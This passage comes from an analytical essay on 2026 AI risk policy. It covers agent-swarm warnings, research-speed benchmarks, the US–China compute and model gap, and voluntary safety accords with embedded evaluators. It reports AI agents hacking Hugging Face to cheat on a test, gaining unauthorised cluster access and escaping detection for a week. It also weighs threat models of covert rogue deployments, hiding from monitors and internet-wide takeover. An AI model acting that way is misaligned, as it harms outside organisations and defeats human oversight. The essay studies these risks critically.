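To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work in two. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The eight tasks cover topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks themselves secret so that they don't end up in training data. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, to work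 under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

They then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same result:

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the model needed

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

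If that continued, the gain after *t* months would be 2^(*t*/3), which is 4-fold after six months and 16-fold after twelve, the two ends of Amodei's window. The range is really much wider, because the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months:

| Doubling time | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 months | 2.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 3.0 months | 4-fold | 16-fold |
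| 1.7 months | about 12-fold | about 130-fold |

Jaffe and Sherburn found a much slower trend in the same study when they measured only the quality of a model's final result, regardless of how much computing it had used. That quality doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, results would get only 1.3 to 1.8 times better over the same six to twelve months. Models are getting very quick at reaching the level of a good expert, but they are improving beyond it more slowly.

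The models also weren't producing new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions, and it found none with a major component missing from the published literature. It found none among the human submissions either, so the result is weaker evidence of a gap between models and people than it first appears. The tasks were also tidier than real research. When the researchers hid the scoring rule from two models on four of the tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

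TasteVal measures hours of computing saved on problems with quick, reliable feedback, so its results don't show that agents will be 16 times better at hacking by September 2027. An attack's success depends on whether the target has a weakness, whether the agent finds it and whether anyone notices in time, and more efficient experiments don't help an agent avoid being noticed. Better research could produce better models, which might then be better at hacking, but nobody has measured how much research gains improve hacking. AISI's tests are more relevant. In them, one generation of models failed every time and the next succeeded every time, a change too sudden to have been predicted from a smooth curve.

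### Testing the 6–12 month warning

Amodei feared that a more capable swarm might seize the whole internet by means of a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that obey a single controller. His window of six to twelve months runs from March to September 2027. For the warning to come true, at least five things would have to hold:

| What must be true | Evidence for it | What is missing |
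|---|---|---|
| Agents can break into well-defended systems unaided | Two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run | A test against active defenders |
| They can do this to a huge variety of systems faster than the owners can repair them | Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face together within hours | Any case that spread beyond a handful of organisations |
| They can keep running after people notice them | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | Any known case of agents surviving a shutdown |
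| They would pursue something this ambitious | The July swarm attacked an outside company in order to cheat on a test | Any sign that agents wanted control of the internet |
| Monitoring fails for long enough | OpenAI took a week to learn of the breach | Evidence that its newer monitoring would fail too |

Agents' ability to break in has the best support, and it improved between July and December. The least supported condition is probably that a swarm could spread across the whole internet. The internet is made up of millions of separately run networks, and criminals have been building botnets for decades without coming close to controlling it. A swarm could move faster than criminals do, and a single unknown flaw in widely used software might give it access to a great many machines at once. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. An attack might not need to reach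 the whole internet to cause the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei estimated, since so many businesses depend on a few large cloud companies.

It would also be hard for the AI agents directing the botnet to keep running. Hijacked home routers can send traffic on command but can't run a frontier model, so the agents would need thousands of specialised chips, and the chips' owners could switch them off. OpenAI began stopping the July test runs on the 19th, the day its alarm went off.

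The most likely way around this is for agents to stay hidden inside an AI company and use its chips, which safety researchers call a rogue deployment. METR assessed this risk in a May report. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR thought agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but did not find that they could make one highly robust. METR did not cover slower ways of undermining human control, such as tampering with safety experiments.

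Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was considerably more worried after the July attack. In a late August post quoted by Platformer, she wrote that agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, just before Amodei's window opens. To her, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That figure is an impression rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how much further there is to go, but she is experienced and had read the transcripts.

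The agents' motives are harder to assess. In July they were trying to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face once they had concluded that it could help. They showed no sign of targeting the internet at large. An agent might seize a huge number of computers for the same sort of reason if they were useful for its task. But a swarm would need to keep pursuing such a goal for weeks, and most of the leading agents' runs had ended by 13 July.

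A jump in ability could make several of the five conditions true at once, because more capable agents would be better at all of the hacking and at hiding from monitors. Even so, a lasting takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 looks unlikely on the public evidence. A much more damaging attack than July's, such as one on a bank or a hospital network, looks quite possible. Two results before then would be better evidence than the absence of a disaster: whether agents can beat a simulated network defended by a live security team, and whether an embedded evaluator finds a deployment that a company didn't know it had.

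### How good is the case for doubt?

A sceptic can accept the facts above and still think the alarm is overdone. The worst known incident involved about 700 agents that had far more time and computing power than customers get, lacked ordinary safeguards and were given a task that was often impossible. They still did little damage. They misread the scoring rules, got in each other's way and never found a way to erase the incriminating records. Since then OpenAI has added monitoring and stricter isolation, and its newest model has the lowest cheating rate Gray Swan has measured. On this reading, AI companies are learning from each failure while failures are still survivable, as airlines do.

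This argument deserves to be taken seriously because ordinary engineering works in much the same way, and the low cheating rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that stronger models must be more dangerous. Its weak point is the assumption that failures will be "survivable". Engineers learn from small failures when the next failure is likely to be about the same size, which is less certain here because the systems change every few months. The models that solved Zero Energy were much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack.

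A short record without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. If one agent incident in ten led to a catastrophe, there would still be about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of seeing none in 19 incidents. The true rate is surely far lower, but 19 mild cases are too few to show how much lower, and they are even weaker evidence about agents that don't exist yet.

### Extinction and the missing number

There is no record of human extinction to draw on, so people rely on expert opinion. In the best-known survey, conducted in late 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a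 10% chance.

The answers depended on the wording. When the question asked about the same outcome specifically as a result of people failing to control AI, the median was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Failing to control AI is only one way the outcome could come about, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than to happen at all. Different respondents answered the two versions, so nobody need have contradicted themselves, but the doubling shows that the estimates aren't very stable. The survey also predates the agents that caused the trouble in 2026.

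The newer evidence can change such a number without fixing it. The standard rule for updating a belief is

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this evidence if disaster is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Suppose two people agree that the Hugging Face attack is three times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that isn't. Someone who put the chance of disaster at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, moves to 3 to 99, which is about 3%. Someone who began at 25%, or 1 to 3, moves to 3 to 3, which is 50%. Their estimates differ because they started from different ones, even though both have seen the same transcripts.

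They might also disagree about the factor of three. An early failure that does little damage but frightens companies into pausing training could make disaster less likely, so the ratio might be below one. A figure like Hubinger's "more than 10%" therefore can't be calculated from the incidents, the cheating rates or TasteVal. It depends mostly on what he already believed about whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, and the data provide little evidence on that question.

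"Won't happen" has the same problem in a more extreme form. Read as a probability, it means zero, and multiplying zero odds by any number still gives zero. Someone who really held that view couldn't revise it after the attack on Hugging Face, or even after a much worse one.

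## Would slowing down let China catch up?

Even someone who thinks a disaster is quite likely could agree with Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down, if they believed China would build the same systems a little later and with less care. The strength of that argument depends mostly on the size of the American lead and on what China would do while the United States held back.

### How far behind are the models?

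Most public estimates compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing the US and China, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models using an index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before the comparison date of 3 December 2026, so Kimi was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

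A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October. Measured to that date, the gap was only 52 days. Willison also reports that on another Artificial Analysis index Kimi scored above Fable 5.1 and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

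Other measurements show the Chinese models further behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the ability that matters most for Amodei's warning, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026). In hacking tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so China seems to have been gaining in this area.

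The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. This is likely because developers tune their models for well-known tests, or because the questions end up in the training data. Estimates that rely on public tests may therefore understate the gap.

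None of these figures includes models that American companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and OpenAI's loss curve in November included an unreleased model clearly better than GPT-6.2 Astra. If American companies typically had such models two months before release, a three-month gap would really be five months. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and a comparison of open weights also leaves out any finished model that they keep closed. The true gap could be longer or shorter than the published figures, but longer seems more likely because American companies have much more computing power to use on unreleased models.

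### The gap in computing power

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's capacity from satellite photographs. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so they used the cooling units at each building to work out how much power the equipment inside could use. They left out a northern group of buildings that had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They then used sales figures to infer which Huawei chips the remaining buildings were likely to hold.

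Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 113,000 working chips, which together have the computing power of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched widely for bigger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

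China is short of chips much more than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, more than 40% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. China is also adding power generation quickly, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says this could help it narrow the gap. But Huawei's 910C chip does about three quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do two and a half times the work of an H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the two disadvantages and estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

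China can be 14 or 25 times behind in computing and only a few months behind in models partly because training one good model doesn't take a whole country's chips. Running at half their top speed, 81,000 H100s would need about 29 days to do 10²⁶ operations, 25 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Huawei's chips would probably do worse in practice, and Horinger has other customers, but a single site of that size is enough for a serious attempt at training a good model.

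A follower also needs less computing than the leader did. Scher and colleagues used an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a company with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would reach the same level about 2.4 years later. The measured gap is much shorter, so Chinese companies must be getting help from somewhere, or American ones must be using most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers.

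The computing gap matters more once a model exists. A company with more chips can run more copies of the model, which allows larger swarms and more experiments. Two countries with equally good models could have very unequal amounts of AI. Chinese technology executives seem well aware of the problem. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that they were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States.

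Trump's claim to be leading "by a lot" is therefore right about chips but doubtful about models. A slowdown like the one Amodei proposed would mainly put the lead in models at risk, because companies could keep building data centres while they slowed training.

### If American progress fell to half speed

How long a slowdown could last before China drew level is a matter of simple arithmetic, once somebody has picked the assumptions. Let *g* be the gap in months. Let *s* be the speed of American progress during the slowdown and *v* the speed of Chinese progress, both as fractions of the normal American speed. Then

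months until China catches up = *g* ÷ (*v* − *s*)

If American progress fell to half speed while China continued at normal speed, China would gain half a month of progress on the US every month. A three-month gap would close in six months, and a seven-month gap in 14.

At half speed, the United States makes three months of progress in those six months, which delays its next models by only three months. A gentler slowdown would last longer but delay them by the same amount. On these assumptions, the United States can't delay its models by more than its initial lead before China catches up, and three to seven months is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment research.

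The assumptions are easy to change, though. The speeds below are invented, and the times are in months:

| Assumption | 3-month gap closes in | 7-month gap closes in |
|---|---|---|
| US at half speed, China unchanged | 6 | 14 |
| US at three-quarters speed, China unchanged | 12 | 28 |
| US at half speed, half of China's progress depends on the US | 12 | 28 |
| US at half speed, China a fifth slower | 10 | 23 |
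| US at half speed, China a fifth faster | about 4 | 10 |
| Both at half speed | never | never |

The least realistic assumption is probably that China learns nothing from American models. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Parekh, 2026) lists three kinds of American help that Chinese companies have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres just outside China, and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). A company that distils can't copy answers that no American model has given yet. So if American companies slow down, the Chinese companies will too, at least to some extent.

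Suppose half of China's progress comes from following American models. When the United States slows to half speed, that half of China's progress slows equally, and *v* falls from 1 to 0.75. The gaps then take 12 and 28 months to close, and the delay doubles to 6 and 14 months. Fourteen months would be within the range Amodei asked for. If all of China's progress came from following, it would never catch up, however much the United States slowed down.

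Nobody knows the true share. *America First* proposes measuring it by working out how much of each foreign release derives from what publicly available American models can already do. If the share is high, a slowdown by American companies alone might work nearly as well as a worldwide agreement, and much sooner. The essay, which is openly speculative, adds that companies could slow their public releases without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That would protect the lead but do little to address Amodei's concern, since the incident that worried him happened during testing inside a company.

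The numbers could also be worse for the United States. AISI's figures suggest that China has recently been gaining in cybersecurity, so *v* may already be above 1 there. American researchers who dislike the slowdown might move abroad. Chinese companies will also be using AI to speed up their own research. If that makes them a fifth faster, a three-month gap closes in about four months.

Recursive self-improvement also changes how much progress a month brings. On the measure that Cotra and Denain analysed, OpenAI's models have improved about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before. At that rate, they improve more in three months than they did in all of 2025. The American lead may therefore be larger than its length in months suggests, but a company that slows down also gives up more progress each month.

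Even if Chinese companies caught up, overtaking would be harder, because a company that has been copying has nobody left to copy once it reaches the front. The United States could also watch the gap and speed up again if it narrowed too much. This option seems to deserve more attention than it gets, because a reversible slowdown is much less risky than the word "brakes" suggests. However, the published measures would miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept secret.

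### Amodei's "toughest dilemma"

Amodei calls China the "toughest dilemma" of slowing down, and he accepts much of Trump's premise. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises a passage in which Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies avoid. If nothing went wrong, he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

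He had made a similar argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, where he imagined a two-year American lead and suggested spending six months of it on making AI safe. The same share of a seven-month lead, a quarter, would be less than eight weeks. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, there would be "no options", because the United States would have to fear both unsafe Chinese systems and Chinese domination.

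Amodei proposes to widen the lead without going faster. He told ChinaTalk that a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding its adversary back. Export controls on chips hold the adversary back, which lowers *v* in the formula. In his September essay he promised that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and in the November sequel the third step of his plan is to work with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

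Bauschard thinks the United States should keep up with China but finds the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would be leading in. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, and a small lead on a benchmark doesn't produce drones without the capacity to manufacture them. This is a fair objection to treating every lost month as a disaster, but it is weaker for hacking, where a better model can be useful within days and doesn't need a factory.

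He also sees a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but assumes when discussing China that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If alignment is as hard as Amodei says, a lead in AI is dangerous whichever country holds it. Amodei would presumably answer that American companies are more careful, but that is harder to assume after an American company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

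Bauschard's most worrying point, for which he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, is that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. If so, export controls and a faster pace both carry a risk that Trump's argument leaves out, and that risk grows as they widen the American lead.

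### Do export controls buy time?

Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He also said that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in countries such as China (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but outside analysts largely agree with him about the chips.

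*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, considers a US sale to China of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026. The sale would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal about 37 Horingers. A government worried about its lead should probably care more about a sale of that size than about its own companies spending a few extra months on safety.

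Smuggling on a smaller scale would help China less. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to produce. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. By then, the weakness of its chips will also be holding it back. Huawei plans to address this by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built this way is not due until 2030.

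The case against export controls is that they push China to do without American technology. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes opponents who would rather sell American technology everywhere and make it the world's standard. They fear that a country cut off from the best chips will develop its own, and that these may eventually be better. Their obvious example is Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term and which is now central to China's AI effort.

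Some Chinese companies say they are already managing with domestic chips. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has compared Huawei's hardware with Nvidia's in leaked remarks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines both in detail. Training one large model on domestic chips would still be a long way from having enough chips to compete broadly. Opponents of the chip controls could be right about the 2030s even if the controls work well until then, but the slowdown Amodei wants would happen in the next year or two.

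The larger doubt about timing concerns distillation and rented chips, which controls on sales don't stop. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the American government and the AI companies acted against both, as well as against smuggling. If those efforts work, a slowdown becomes safer for the United States, but they also remove the reason to expect China to slow down automatically. A Chinese company that can no longer copy American models will progress more slowly at first, but its progress will no longer depend on those models.

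### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The table has only one row in which China never catches up on its own, the one where both countries slow down. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed guardrails for AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xi made a state visit to Washington less than two weeks after Trump's remarks in Doonbeg. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

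The visit produced a modest result. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to open a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific new AI developments". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes an agreement to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other of incidents. Amodei calls this an incident reporting hotline, and in November he applauded the White House for taking steps to establish one.

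A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without slowing anything down. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might well take it for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain that a test had gone wrong, but only if they knew about the incident. OpenAI took a week to notice July's attack, and Australia, a close US ally, heard about the Medicare breach months late.

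On 26 September, two days after the White House meeting, Trump rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up" and that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Around 1 October he again rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

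"Integrate" suggests that he was thinking of shared technology, and he has a point that the country in the lead would lose by sharing it. But safety agreements don't have to involve sharing technology. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles without showing each other how to build them, and two countries could similarly agree to report incidents or cap the size of training runs while keeping their models secret. Some safety research does make models more useful, so the line between cooperating on safety and sharing technology is not perfectly clear. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts described AI as a risk that both countries share but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

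Chinese reactions to Amodei show one such obstacle. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, apparently relaying China's *Global Times*, reported criticism of his proposed restrictions as "hostile" and "groundless" (Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026)). Amodei wants both countries to slow down while the United States keeps China short of chips, which would understandably look to Beijing like a proposal to keep China behind permanently.

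On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi again urged the two countries to deal with its security risks together and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi's appeals are only weak evidence against the assumption that China would keep racing if the US slowed down, because a country that is behind gains from almost any slowdown by the leader, and calling for human control commits it to nothing. An offer from Xi to limit both countries' largest training runs, with inspectors in Horinger and Tennessee, would show whether he meant it.

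## Are voluntary promises enough?

Trump would not agree to limit AI together with China, but at home he accepted a set of safety promises. On Tuesday 29 September 2026, 16 days after saying in Doonbeg that the feared events "won't happen", he signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI, which many reports still call xAI. Amodei, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. Martinez (2026) reports in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* that the White House printed Trump's title as "President of the Unites States".

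### What the companies signed

The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, holds the text of the accord, which is one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes its central phrase, "four layers of controls and auditing". In outline, each company promises to:

1. put internal controls on its models
2. check internally that those controls work
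3. have outsiders audit them
4. have an independent committee of its board review the results.

The controls are supposed to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of each model, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They are also supposed to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, which fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The accord therefore treats misalignment as a real problem for companies to manage, two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax.

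The four layers offer less protection than they seem to, because they don't fail independently. If they did, and each missed a fifth of all problems, together they would miss only one problem in 625 (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). But an auditor works largely from what the company's staff have recorded, and the board committee reads the company's own progress reports. If the internal monitoring fails to detect a problem, as happened for a week in July, the other layers may well miss it too.

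A company may also notice a problem and not act on it. While the executives were at the White House, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball adds that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing. An independent board committee might help, because warnings would also reach people other than the managers who want to release a model.

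None of the four commitments limits how fast a company can train its next model. Amodei signed anyway but told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. David Sacks, who had wanted the companies to restrain themselves, was more satisfied and wrote that they were now "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said it was practical to leave the work to them because models are very complex and it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab" anyone who used a model for harm. The threat of arrest might deter a criminal who uses AI, but it does little to stop an agent that attacks without being told to.

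The same day, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". Federal agencies are to use the new name in official documents, and Trump asked Congress to write it into law. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord uses the term in this broad sense, so it covers today's models. The new name could cause trouble in Congress, because Bernie Sanders's bill to ban "artificial superintelligence" now sounds like a ban on everything the government calls Super Intelligence.

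### Deadlines without penalties

On the day of the signing, Trump also spoke of creating a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice-President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent among its members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It would consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and the AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

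The accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The task force then met the six companies, and on 3 December the White House published what they had agreed. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

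Setting dates is real progress because it makes promises much easier to check. But some of the promises require very little, since Anthropic and OpenAI have had safety teams for years. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply while doing different things. The auditors will arrive a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

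Breaking a voluntary promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertised an outside audit it never carried out could be deceiving its customers. In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had demanded documents from both companies in a consumer protection investigation. But the FTC would be punishing companies for misleading people about their safety work, so a company that promised less, or nothing, would be at less risk.

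### What the government had already done

The administration's earlier actions are hard to reconcile with Trump's words in Doonbeg. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their new models before release. Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but called off the event because he disliked the text. Newsday quoted him telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" over China.

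Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. It created a process for companies to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and two agencies had 30 days to decide which models to cover. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws (CGTN, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and NOTUS quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

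Ten days later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

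When Trump said in September that "we could put guardrails", his government had already shown that it could take a frontier model off the market for 19 days. Its policy was much stricter than his words. It was also less predictable than an ordinary law, because companies and the public couldn't read the rules. In August, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish details of the review process it was discussing with the companies. Four days before Trump spoke in Doonbeg, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, urged him to release the framework. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release it in early November.

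Nobody outside the government can tell whether the June action followed from a test result. Basu calls Amodei a bogeyman of Trump's movement, so observers may reasonably wonder whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way. A defender of the administration could say that it treated a new technology as a cautious government should, keeping the formal rules light, stepping in when a particular model worried it and withdrawing within weeks. Published criteria would help the government as well, since it could show that it had applied them fairly.

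### Evaluators inside the companies

The part of Amodei's September plan that companies have carried out furthest is the use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The two differ in ways that matter:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | mid-November |
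| Evaluators | six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | close to an employee's | within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | narrow redactions only | confidential information |

OpenAI has invited more organisations, which should bring in a wider range of skills. Anthropic has given the METR staff more freedom, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Much depends on how OpenAI uses the word "confidential", because nearly everything an evaluator would want to report about an unreleased model is confidential in the ordinary sense. If a company releases a new model every three or four months, a report that arrives three months late may describe a model customers have stopped using.

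An agreed scope can also leave out the most interesting events. The end date that OpenAI set for the investigation of the July attack may have had this effect.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is apt when it comes to access. But a bank examiner works for a government agency that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave. METR's staff have no such power and are there at Anthropic's invitation. If they found something alarming and Anthropic ignored it, they could publish a report or resign. That threat has some force against a company preparing to list its shares, but perhaps less against one that is falling behind and feels it has little to lose.

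Six people may also be too few. The three who investigated the July attack already had more records than they could read. A permanent team can learn where to look, a big advantage over a short visit, but it faces the output of a whole company. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods would affect both. Heidy Khlaaf's doubts about the evaluators' independence also apply here.

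Evaluators rely on employees to tell them what is worth examining, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether employees can do so safely. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that the three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

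OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". That may be true. A company can have good reasons to control how its secrets are shared, and outsiders haven't seen the messages. Either way, an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator will probably hesitate to contact one, and the three said in a letter that they feared this kind of effect. OpenAI's November agreements would be more reassuring if they specified exactly what staff may share with the four organisations.

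### Why Amodei wants a law

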